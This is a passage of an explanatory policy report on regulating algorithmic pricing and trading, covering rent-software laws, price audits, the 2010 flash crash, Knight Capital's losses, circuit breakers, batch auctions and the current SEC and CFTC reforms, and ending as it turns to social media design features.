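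Higher rents also don't necessarily mean that landlords are colluding. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that sharing information can change prices even when landlords are still competing, and they are developing a method to separate this effect from that of collusion. A ban on pooling data would remove the part of the increase that comes from better information, but landlords might still be able to coordinate using public data.

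No one has yet measured well how bans on the software affect rents. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026), blames bans for rent increases of 7.3% in New York City and 16.9% in San Francisco over the past year. But it does not compare these cities with similar ones that have no ban, and New York's ban had been in force for only about half of that year. The decree's effect will also be hard to measure, because RealPage began changing its software before the settlement.

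### State laws

Unlike a consent decree, which covers one company, a state law can cover every vendor and landlord. McQuade (2025) argues that new laws should target the critical features of schemes like RealPage's without burdening the rest. Legislators have disagreed about which features are critical.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more people use and that takes in competitors' data to influence prices. Using one is not illegal in itself, but it becomes illegal as part of a conspiracy or when someone coerces another person into adopting the recommended price. This is a conduct rule, although which cases it covers depends on a property of the software. The law also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs need only allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, without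 having to rule out independent action.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to housing. It targets software that collects rents or other lease information from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends terms. The main test is the software's design, but a landlord who follows its recommendations breaks the law only if they do so knowingly or recklessly.

Connecticut's law depends almost entirely on design. Since January 2026 it has barred landlords from setting rents with software that uses competitors' nonpublic data. San Francisco has had a similar ban since October 2024. The city's *Algorithmic devices that set rent are prohibited in San Francisco* defines the banned devices as software that performs calculations on such data.

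| Rent software | California | New York | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor pools landlords' private leases | Illegal only with conspiracy or coercion | Illegal | Illegal |
| A vendor collects only the rents that landlords advertise | Illegal only with conspiracy or coercion | Illegal | Legal |
| Each landlord runs a separate program on his own records | Legal | Legal | Legal |

The laws also differ in what someone has to prove. In Connecticut, an investigator must find out whether the software used private data in its calculation. In New York, the investigator only has to show that the software used data from several landlords. This is easier to check, but the rule also covers ordinary market analysis. In California, plaintiffs still need evidence of an agreement or pressure. None of the three laws covers separate programs that learn on their own to keep rents high, which is the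 clearest case of emergent harm.

Cities also let tenants sue. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic rent pricing litigation expands under new state and local laws* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1,000 per violation and per month in Santa Ana, California. In Philadelphia, tenants can claim three times their losses or $2,000 per violation, and a lawsuit against Willow Bridge is testing the law.

### Auditing prices instead of code

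A regulator could check whether the software's prices make sense for a competing seller, without restricting the software itself. Regret, as discussed earlier, compares a seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a stricter measure, *calibrated regret*. The auditor groups the days by the price the seller charged and checks, for each group, whether a different price would have earned more.

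Suppose the two online pharmacies have the same costs and demand as before, and the rival charges $10 on half the days and $20 on the other half. The pharmacy under audit charges $14 on the $10 days and $18 on the $20 days.

| Prices | Profit when rival charges $10 | Profit when rival charges $20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prices it charged, $14 and $18 | $468 | $1,196 | $832 |
| The best single price, $14.10 | $464 | $1,192 | $828 |
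| The best price for each group, $12.10 and $16.10 | $504 | $1,232 | $868 |

This pharmacy would pass a test of ordinary regret, because no single price would have earned it more than the $832 a day it makes. But every day it charges $1.90 more than that day's most profitable price. Its calibrated regret is $36 a day, the difference between the $868 it could have made at those prices and the $832 it makes.

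The auditor has to know what the seller would have earned at other prices. In the first version of the audit, the seller's program had to try a wide range of prices so that the auditor could work this out from its records. Hartline, Wang and Zhang relaxed the requirement in 2025. Their auditor calculates the highest regret consistent with the records, so a seller who keeps too little evidence may fail.

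They also showed how a seller could cheat by overstating its costs. If the pharmacy claimed that each pack cost it $8.80 instead of $5, $14 and $18 would be its most profitable prices and it would pass. The auditor therefore has to decide which costs are reasonable. That is easier for allergy tablets than for flats, where the cost of letting today depends on what the next applicant might pay. A pharmacy also makes thousands of sales a month, while a landlord may let a flat once a year.

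In the earlier case of the fast and slow pharmacies, even the stricter measure would clear the fast one and flag the slow one.

### Marketplace rules that reward price cuts

A marketplace can also make collusion less profitable by changing which sellers buyers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied this in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, using theory and simulated sellers that learned by trial and error.

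Suppose both pharmacies sell through one marketplace at $20. As before, each earns $1,080 a day and could gain $152 on the first day by cutting its price. Now the marketplace shows buyers only the cheapest pharmacy, and divides them equally if the prices are the same. Some customers who prefer the hidden pharmacy buy nothing, so total sales fall from 144 packs a day to about 130, and each pharmacy earns $972. If one cuts its price by ten cents, it gets every buyer and earns about $1,936, so the gain from a price cut is now $964 instead of $152.

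However, the rule also makes punishment harsher. The rival can undercut in return until neither seller makes a profit, and a single day without the $972 wipes out the gain. Patient sellers could therefore still collude. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest found that a stronger rule that takes past behaviour into account works even against sellers who care as much about the distant future as about today.

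Under a rule of this kind, a pharmacy that wins the top place by cutting its price might keep it until its rival undercuts it by more than $7, as long as it doesn't raise its price again. If it cut its price to $12, the rival could not take the place back without selling below cost. The first pharmacy could then earn about $1,109 a day for as long as it liked, more than the $972 a day from colluding. In the simulations, simple rules worked less well because the programs could learn to take turns in the top place. Rules that used past behaviour disrupted this and lowered prices.

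Buyers get lower prices but less choice, since the marketplace hides a seller that some of them prefer. The marketplace also needs a reason to lower prices, and one that takes a percentage of each sale may not always gain from doing so. A regulator could impose the rule, but someone would have to choose the size of the head start. If it were only $3, the highest price safe from retaliation would be $8. A pharmacy would earn $518 a day at that price, so a patient one would do better to keep colluding.

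## Trading halts and order checks after the 2010 flash crash

Rules for pricing software are too new for anyone to have measured their effects well, but stock market rules have a longer record. American exchanges have had automatic trading halts since 1988, and regulators added more safeguards after a crash in May 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The authorities also prosecuted a trader over the crash, so we can compare punishing a person's conduct with changing the market's design.

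### How the crash happened

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. In September 2010 their staff published a joint report reconstructing the crash. On the afternoon of 6 May, share prices were already falling because of fears about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses on its shares. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies.

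The fund used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Heavy trading that afternoon didn't mean there were plenty of buyers, as it usually does. High-speed trading firms bought the first contracts, but they never hold many for long, so they soon began selling, often to one another. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If trading firms then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000 in a minute, the program would sell 3,600, although nobody new wanted to buy. The fund finished selling in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken it more than five hours.

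Between 2:41 and 2:44, E-mini futures fell about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but increased their holdings by only about 200. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

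Shares took longer to recover. Many firms had switched off their trading programs because the prices looked wrong, and some customers' orders went through at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m.

The staff's account of the crash does not depend on anyone having broken the law. *The Flash Crash*, a set of research slides based on records of every E-mini trade, reports that high-speed firms traded in the same way on 6 May as on the three days before. The difference on 6 May was that, for a short time, far more long-term investors wanted to sell than to buy. An inspector examining any one firm's program that week would probably have found nothing to correct.

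### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London-based trader, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one plans to cancel. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply might enter a huge order to sell slightly above the current price. Other traders' programs detect a surplus of sellers and lower their own prices. The spoofer then buys at the lower price and cancels the sell order.

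According to the CFTC (2016), Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini price on at least 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014, including the day of the crash, and contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders that day. A court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British prison and a year of home confinement, according to his lawyers, Dechert (2020).

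How much Sarao contributed to the crash is disputed. The authorities said his false orders helped start it (BNN Bloomberg, 2020). Fortune (2016) argued that wider circumstances also played a major role. It also reported that the SEC's original explanation, the mutual fund's order, had drawn wide criticism, including from the exchange that runs the E-mini market. Sarao's admission is part of a settlement and doesn't measure his effect on the price. He also admitted to manipulation on at least 11 other days, none of which had a similar crash, so his orders alone cannot have caused this one.

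The prosecution improved the policing of spoofing. Sarao showed investigators videos of his trading and explained how to recognise cheats, and the government reprogrammed its detection software. Prosecutors have since charged more than a dozen people, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. But if the fund's order and the trading firms' reactions could cause a crash without Sarao's spoofing, convicting every spoofer would not prevent another crash.

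### Limits on prices and checks on orders

The design response came much sooner. Within weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with the exchanges to limit how far a single share's price could move before trading paused. The system they eventually adopted, called limit up–limit down, sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, so a share that has averaged $40 can't trade below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. This rule would have prevented anyone from selling a $40 share for a penny, whether the cause was a spoofer, a mutual fund or a typing mistake.

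The SEC also adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010. It requires brokers that send orders directly to an exchange to have automatic controls that block mistaken orders, and that stop further orders once a customer or the broker itself passes a preset financial limit. These requirements are close to a design rule, because an inspector can test whether an oversized order gets through. But the controls need only be "reasonably designed", which leaves the broker some choice. The rest of the rule sets process duties. A broker must describe its controls in writing and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

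### How the checks failed at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Order checks were meant to prevent losses like this, and the rule requiring them was already in force. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the loss happened.

Knight's order-routing software split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that stopped this feature once an order was complete, and did not test the feature again. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused the signal that had once switched on the old feature, so when orders with that signal reached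 the eighth server, the old feature sent orders to the market without stopping.

The server turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of other shares. Its trades also moved prices for other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

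Knight already had many of the safeguards, but they did not trigger any action. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but reaching it did not stop new orders. If the positions grew steadily, an automatic stop at that limit would have ended the incident in about a second. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions but not limits, sent no alerts, and ran late on busy days. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old feature, but staff generally didn't read messages of that type. While the orders were still going out, Knight removed the new software from the seven working servers, which then began to fail in the same way.

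Knight had also gone through the process that the rule required. Its compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but did not consider what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012. After an earlier error cost $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight fixed the system involved without considering whether similar errors could occur in other systems.

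The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the rule. That was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it probably added little to the firm's reasons to be careful. The case is some evidence against the view that firms will protect themselves if they bear the cost of their errors, because Knight bore most of the cost and had still overlooked the danger. It also suggests that the most useful part of the rule was the most specific, the requirement for an automatic stop. Knight had not built a stop that covered the whole firm.

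### When halts help and when they make things worse

The best evidence for halts is the five-second trading pause in 2010, after which the price of the E-mini recovered. But this is only one event, and the price might have recovered without the pause. The evidence on longer halts is less encouraging.

On 24 August 2015, American share prices fell sharply at the opening after a sell-off in China. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts and an SEC study that concluded that opening procedures and trading rules had made matters worse. According to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, an SEC commissioner cited an estimate that about 85% of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which are funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. Some of these funds sold for far less than the value of the shares they held.

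Normally, when a fund's price falls below the value of the shares it holds, traders buy the fund and sell those shares, which closes the gap. They can't do this safely when some of the shares have stopped trading. The price limits can then hold a wrong price in place. Suppose a fund holds shares worth $100, but a rush of sellers has pushed its price down to $70. With a 5% band, nobody may pay more than $73.50, even if buyers would pay $95. The price sticks at the limit and trading stops again, so a series of halts delays the recovery even though each one follows the rule.

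Market-wide halts have a mixed record too. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes the American halt of 1997 and the Chinese halts of January 2016. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey), an article from MIT's business school, covers the halts of March 2020.

| Market | First halt | Next step | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1997 | 350-point fall (4.5%), 30 minutes | 550-point fall, closed for the day | Prices hit the second limit 24 minutes after trading resumed, but the market steadied the next day |
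| China, January 2016 | 5% fall, 15 minutes | 7% fall, closed for the day | On 4 January, prices hit the second limit 7 minutes after trading resumed |
| United States, March 2020 | 7% fall, 15 minutes | 13% fall, another 15 minutes | Four first halts in 10 days, and no second halt |

China's regulator suspended its rule on 7 January, after falling prices triggered both limits and ended that day's trading within half an hour. A later study, *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

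Traders have long suspected that a halt pulls prices towards the level that triggers it, which they call the *magnet effect*. Chen and colleagues explain it with a model of two groups of investors. In an example, the optimists think a share is worth $110 and the pessimists think it is worth $90. While the market is open, the price is roughly an average of the two, weighted by each group's wealth, so it is $100 if the groups are equally rich. The optimists have borrowed money to hold extra shares, which is reasonably safe as long as they can sell quickly when bad news arrives. Once trading stops they cannot sell, and a further fall could cost them more than they own, so they have to sell shares to repay their loans before the halt. The only buyers are the pessimists, who won't pay more than $90.

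Optimists who see the trigger approaching start selling early, which pushes the price towards the trigger. The effect is stronger when there are fewer pessimists. If the optimists own 80% of the wealth, the price falls by $16, from its normal $106 to $90, instead of by $10. The model also explains how a regulator could set the trigger too tight. A regulator who relies on records from a time without halts will underestimate how often prices will fall by 5%, because the halt itself makes such falls more common.

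The 2017 model deliberately leaves out panic and poor information, the main reasons for having halts, so it measures the harm halts do but not their benefits. The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), concludes that halts can leave investors better or worse off overall. It also tests the model on E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020. As prices approached a trigger, they swung more widely, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased, as the model predicts. But prices usually swing more in a falling market, so this evidence supports the model's explanation without proving it.

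*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that, for a small group of stocks with their own price ceilings, the pull of the ceiling on their prices became six times as strong once the whole market was close to triggering a circuit breaker.

Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, told Vereckey that triggers should be wider in markets with larger normal price swings, such as China's. He also doubts that price alone is a good trigger, and thinks regulators should look for direct signs of disorder. He found no obvious signs of disorder before the halts of March 2020, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical paper, finds that a trigger based on volatility weakens the magnet effect. The length of a halt should matter too, since few investors would rush to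 sell for fear of being unable to trade for five seconds.

### Why the CFTC chose principles

The CFTC, which regulates futures markets, proposed detailed rules for traders' software in 2015 and later abandoned them. The proposal, Regulation Automated Trading, would have required some automated trading firms to register and to hand over their source code without a subpoena. It also listed the controls that trading firms, their brokers and the exchanges would each have to install. After objections that these controls overlapped, a 2016 version required them at two levels instead of three, but the industry still opposed it.

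The CFTC voted three to two in 2020 to withdraw the proposal, and *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) includes the commissioners' statements. Heath Tarbert, then chair, argued that the 2015 list of controls would have been "frozen in time", although trading volumes had since grown by more than 50%. He thought exchanges understood the risks better than the CFTC did. Brian Quintenz, another commissioner, said the demand for source code was likely unconstitutional.

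Instead of the detailed rules, the CFTC (2020) adopted three principles for futures exchanges. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, put all electronic orders through risk controls before they trade, and promptly report significant disruptions. The rules and controls only have to be "reasonably designed" for this purpose.

Rostin Behnam, who voted against the withdrawal, objected that the principles required nothing new of exchanges and never defined a disruption. He pointed to autumn 2019, when message traffic in one futures market reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties afterwards, but Behnam thought a required limit on messages could have prevented the surge. Dan Berkovitz, the other dissenter, noted that a rule already required exchanges, in general terms, to control such risks (Federal Register, 2020).

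The Knight case gives the dissenters some support. The Market Access Rule also required "reasonably designed" controls, and Knight's own reviewers concluded that its controls met that standard. But exchanges are easier to supervise than brokers because there are fewer of them, and each can see all the orders in its market.

### The rules in 2026 and AI trading

Price limits and the Market Access Rule are still in force, and the SEC is considering how to extend price limits to trading around the clock. Clancy (2026) reports in *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* that participants at a September roundtable warned that the proposed bands could leave shares trading at unrealistic values. The danger is similar to that of August 2015. If important news breaks at 3 a.m., when few people are trading, a band around the old price can stop the share from reaching its new value.

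Members of Congress questioned the SEC about the safety of AI trading after the broker Robinhood introduced AI trading tools, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). The Bank of England is exploring "kill switches" that would cut off trading in an AI-driven crisis, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). A person or an automatic test would have to decide when to use the switch. Knight's staff could have disconnected the faulty system at any time during those 45 minutes, but had no instructions on when to do so.

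The CFTC held a forum on AI agents on 28 October. Its agenda listed discussion topics but proposed no rules, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that Michael Selig, the agency's chair, promised a "grounded" approach. He also asked who is accountable when software trades crypto for its users, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026).

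Existing safeguards cover many AI agents because they apply to an order regardless of who or what placed it. If an agent trades shares through a broker, the broker's controls must stop it at the preset limit. One broker cannot tell that agents at 20 others are selling the same share, but the price limits would still apply to their combined effect on its price. Software that holds its own crypto can trade without a broker, so no firm has the duty to check its orders first.

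## Batch auctions and speed bumps as answers to the race for trading speed

Halts and order checks deal with days when trading goes wrong, but fast trading also costs investors money on ordinary days, when every program works as intended and nobody breaks a rule. Trading firms spend heavily to react to public news a few millionths of a second before their rivals, and the winners profit at the expense of those who were slower to change their prices.

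### Why continuous trading rewards speed

Most stock exchanges trade continuously. The exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell, and processes new messages one at a time as they arrive. Many of the offers come from market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices, called the spread.

Suppose a share is worth $10.00 and a market maker offers to sell 1,000 shares at $10.01. Good news then lifts the share's value to $10.10. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, while nine other fast firms send orders to buy at $10.01. The exchange processes the ten messages one at a time, even if they arrive at almost the same instant. If all the firms are equally fast, the market maker has a one in ten chance of cancelling in time. Otherwise it loses $90 to the firm whose order is processed first. Traders call this sniping, and economists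 call it *latency arbitrage*, profiting from a price that is out of date for a tiny fraction of a second.

The market maker loses $81 on average each time such news arrives. If that happens once for every 100 ordinary trades of 1,000 shares, the market maker has to widen the spread enough to earn an extra 81 cents on each of those trades to break even. Other investors therefore pay for the sniping, though each pays very little.

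The race also wastes money. Firms pay for microwave links between cities, programs built into hardware and space next to the exchange's computers. If one firm becomes five microseconds (millionths of a second) faster, its rivals have to catch up, and then the race is as close as before. Each firm's spending makes sense given what the others spend, just as each driver in Braess's paradox had a good reason to use the new road.

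It is hard to see what a conduct rule against sniping could forbid. The news is public, and the buyer pays a price that the seller posted. Unlike Sarao, who placed false orders, the buyer deceives nobody. A law against sniping would have to stop traders from accepting an offer too quickly.

### How frequent auctions would work

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the race for trading speed on the design of the exchange and proposed a different design, the *frequent batch auction*. The exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, then finds the single price at which buyers want as many shares as sellers offer and makes all the trades at that price.

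Suppose the fastest buyer can react to news 0.1 milliseconds sooner than the market maker. In continuous trading, the buyer wins every time. If there is an auction every 100 milliseconds, the market maker usually has time to cancel its outdated quote before the next one. The buyer's speed matters only if the news arrives during the 0.1 milliseconds when the buyer can still get an order in before the auction but the market maker can no longer cancel. That is 0.1% of the interval, or about one piece of news in a thousand.

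Even then, the buyer probably won't get the shares for $10.01. If two fast firms each want all 1,000 shares, the higher bid wins, so each firm gains by outbidding the other until the price is close to $10.10. The market maker then sells its shares for about what they are worth.

The interval between auctions has to be long enough to reduce the advantage of speed. With an auction every 0.2 milliseconds, the buyer's speed would still matter half the time. But with an auction once a minute, investors would have to wait, and a market maker that had just bought shares might be unable to sell them for a minute while their price fell.

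In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that auctions would also make markets more stable. Continuous trading is designed as if computers were infinitely fast, which they are not. Auctions would encourage market makers to offer more shares at each price, which should make brief crashes less likely.

### Measuring the race in London

Budish and colleagues estimated that sniping between one futures contract and one fund, both of which track the S&P 500, was worth about $75 million a year. Nobody knew the total value of sniping, because ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, identified these attempts using the messages that traders and the exchange send each other. When a trader is too late to buy or to cancel, the exchange notifies the trader, so its messages show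 who lost the race. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to get these records from the London Stock Exchange. They contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

Aquilina and colleagues counted an event as a race when at least two traders went after the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second trader could not have been reacting to the first. The longest gap allowed was usually about 200 microseconds and never more than 500. To value each race, the researchers compared its price with the market price shortly afterwards.

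They found an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, for each of the 100 largest companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's system. Races took up less than a twentieth of a second of each company's trading day but accounted for about 22% of the value traded.

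Six firms won 82% of the races. Other firms supplied more than half of the offers that race winners took. The average race was worth about £2, but there were about 71,000 races a day, worth roughly £132,000 a day in total.

Aquilina and colleagues calculated that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. An investor who traded £1 million of shares would save about £50 of a £300 cost. They estimate the sums at stake at about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion in share trading worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. They accept that these costs are too small to worry ordinary households saving for retirement, but say that large investors would notice them. The 17% comes from a model that assumes competition would make market makers pass on their savings. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one exchange.

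Now that races can be counted, a regulator could in theory charge the winners for the harm, which would be an outcome rule. But the charge would depend on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. Ending the races would cut trading costs by 7% if the limit is 50 microseconds and by 42% if it is 3 milliseconds. An auction doesn't require anyone to decide which trades were races.

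### What happened when Taiwan gave up auctions

Taiwan's was the only large stock exchange that relied mainly on batch auctions. Between 2010 and 2014 it shortened the time between auctions from 25 seconds to 5, and Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that this made the market work better overall. On 23 March 2020 the exchange switched to continuous trading, which it expected to be more efficient and to give traders more information before they traded (Taipei Times, 2020).

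If Budish and colleagues are right, Taiwan's switch to continuous trading should have increased sniping and made trading more expensive. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) tested this on Taiwan's 100 largest companies in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*. Because the switch coincided with the start of the pandemic, they matched each company with a similar one in South Korea and left February, March and April out of their main comparison.

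They found that market makers lost 36% more to price moves that came just after a trade, which is the kind of loss that sniping causes. The rest of the market makers' margin, which covers their equipment, their profit and the risk of holding shares, fell by 11%. Together, this raised the cost of trading by about 5%. For the third of companies whose shares traded least, the two effects cancelled out. They found no clear change in how quickly prices reflected news.

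Citadel Securities, one of the largest high-speed trading firms, reached the opposite conclusion in *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), which compares Taiwan with Hong Kong. The TRADE reported the firm's estimates that volatility fell by 18% and that Taiwan's switch to continuous trading saved investors $550 million.

| After the switch | Compared with South Korea (Indriawan and colleagues) | Compared with Hong Kong (Citadel Securities) |
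|---|---|---|
| Spread between buying and selling prices | 13% wider | Narrower |
| Price swings | 5% larger | 18% smaller |
| Trading volume | 6% higher | Higher |

Both studies depend on how well the comparison market shows what would have happened in Taiwan without the switch. Indriawan and colleagues chose South Korea partly because its response to the pandemic was similar, and they compared matched companies instead of whole markets. Adding back the pandemic's first months gave similar results. Citadel Securities makes money from continuous trading, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make its figures wrong. Both studies found more trading, but this doesn't show that investors were better off, because each successful snipe counts as a trade.

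Neither study tests the proposal directly. Taiwan's auctions were five seconds apart, 50 times the interval Budish and colleagues suggested. That is a long time for a market maker to hold shares it wants to sell, which may be why some costs fell after the switch. Auctions every tenth of a second might prevent most of the sniping without that drawback, but no large exchange has used them for all its trading.

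### Speed bumps and optional auctions

Some exchanges have kept continuous trading but added a short delay, called a speed bump. The best-known example is IEX, an American exchange that passes incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds.

A delay that applies to everyone doesn't change who wins an ordinary race. If a sniper's order leaves five microseconds before the market maker's cancellation, it still arrives five microseconds earlier. But the delay does protect orders whose prices IEX updates itself. Suppose an investor tells IEX to sell at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices across all exchanges, which is $10.00. The midpoint jumps to $10.10, and a sniper rushes to buy from the investor at $10.00. IEX receives the other exchanges' prices without the delay, so it has already moved the investor's price to $10.10 when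 the sniper's order arrives.

The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016. In 2020 it approved a type of order that lets IEX change a publicly displayed price when its formula predicts that the market is about to move. Citadel Securities sued to block the order type, and a federal appeals court ruled against the firm in 2022.

Other exchanges wanted to delay only the traders who accept offers, giving market makers time to cancel theirs. That would protect ordinary offers as well, but a market maker could then advertise an attractive price and withdraw it whenever someone tried to trade. In 2019 the CFTC allowed an exchange run by ICE to use a three-millisecond delay of this kind for gold and silver futures. The following year the SEC rejected a proposal from Cboe, which runs several exchanges, for a four-millisecond version for shares.

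Cboe also runs periodic auctions in Europe alongside continuous trading. Each auction starts when a buy order and a sell order match, and it lasts up to a tenth of a second. These auctions grew quickly in 2018, after the EU limited trading in dark pools, where traders can hide their orders. Part of that growth came from traders who needed a substitute for dark pools, so it is weak evidence of how many wanted to avoid snipers.

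The SEC approved similar auctions on one of Cboe's smaller American exchanges in 2021, again alongside continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues caution that optional auctions are hard to evaluate because traders choose where to trade. If patient investors move to the auctions, costs there may look low because of who is trading rather than how the auctions are designed. The same problem affects any comparison of IEX with other exchanges.

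### Why regulators have not required auctions

Exchanges have little reason to adopt auctions on their own. Indriawan and colleagues emphasise that exchanges earn more when trading volume rises, as it did in Taiwan. Budish has argued that they earn their money mainly from selling data and fast connections, not from trading fees, according to a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*. On either account, ending the race would cost them money. An exchange that switched alone could lose income to those that didn't, which is an argument for a rule that covers every exchange.

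Requiring batch auctions would change the whole market to remove a cost that most investors don't notice, and the best real-world evidence is disputed. The Taiwanese results also suggest that a single auction interval might not suit every company, since rarely traded shares gained nothing from auctions. In the United States, an SEC rule would cover only shares, so the race would continue in futures unless the CFTC acted too.

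*Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, a theoretical paper that finds advantages in auctions, notes that they "have not caught on" and calls for market experiments to learn why. An American experiment could fail in court, as the SEC's trial of different trading fees did.

An American rule also discourages auctions. Since 2005 the trade-through rule has generally stopped an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than one displayed on another exchange. The rule protects only prices that traders can get immediately. The SEC decided in 2016 that IEX's delay was short enough to qualify, but the wait for an auction could be almost 300 times as long. Other exchanges could ignore an auction exchange's prices, even though it would still have to respect theirs.

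### American reform in 2025 and 2026

The SEC came closest to requiring auctions in December 2022. Trading firms fill many orders from small investors without sending them to an exchange. The SEC proposed that many of these orders first go through an auction lasting 100 to 300 milliseconds, in which other traders could offer a better price. It wanted to increase competition for these orders rather than to end sniping. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

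In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing the trade-through rule, arguing that it has made trading more expensive and complicated. SEC chair Paul Atkins called the rule "a grave misstep" (Law360, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*). He had voted against it as a commissioner (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Proposes Eliminating Equities Trade-Through Rule*).

Citadel Securities opposes the repeal, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网's *华尔街巨头Citadel反对SEC废除股票最佳执行规则* (2026). The firm says it would save only about $250,000 a day in compliance costs. It expects brokers to send more orders away from the public exchanges, which would give traders less reason to post good prices there. It suggests keeping the protection only for exchanges that handle a minimum volume of trading.

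An SEC official expects the repeal in the first quarter of 2027, according to *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026). The agency also plans to rewrite the rules on market data, the cap on exchanges' access fees and the minimum step between prices. *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that the SEC could propose further changes early in 2027.

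These reforms would keep continuous trading, but some could affect the race. The same share trades on many exchanges, so a price change on one starts a race to snipe outdated prices on the others. If the repeal led some small exchanges to close, there would be fewer such prices to snipe. An auction exchange would also no longer have to match prices elsewhere. However, a small exchange whose prices the rule now protects, such as IEX, would lose the guarantee that other exchanges respect those prices.

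## Can courts and regulators show which social media features cause harm?

Aquilina and colleagues could count the races between stock traders because an exchange records every message it receives. Social media companies keep equally detailed records of what people watch and when they stop. But the harms that worry parents and regulators, such as lost sleep, anxiety and depression, mostly happen away from the app and have many other causes.

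The dispute centres on four features. Infinite scroll loads more posts whenever a user nears the bottom of the page, so the page never ends. Autoplay starts the next video without a tap. Push notifications prompt people to return after they close the app. The recommender system picks posts largely by predicting what will hold each person's attention.

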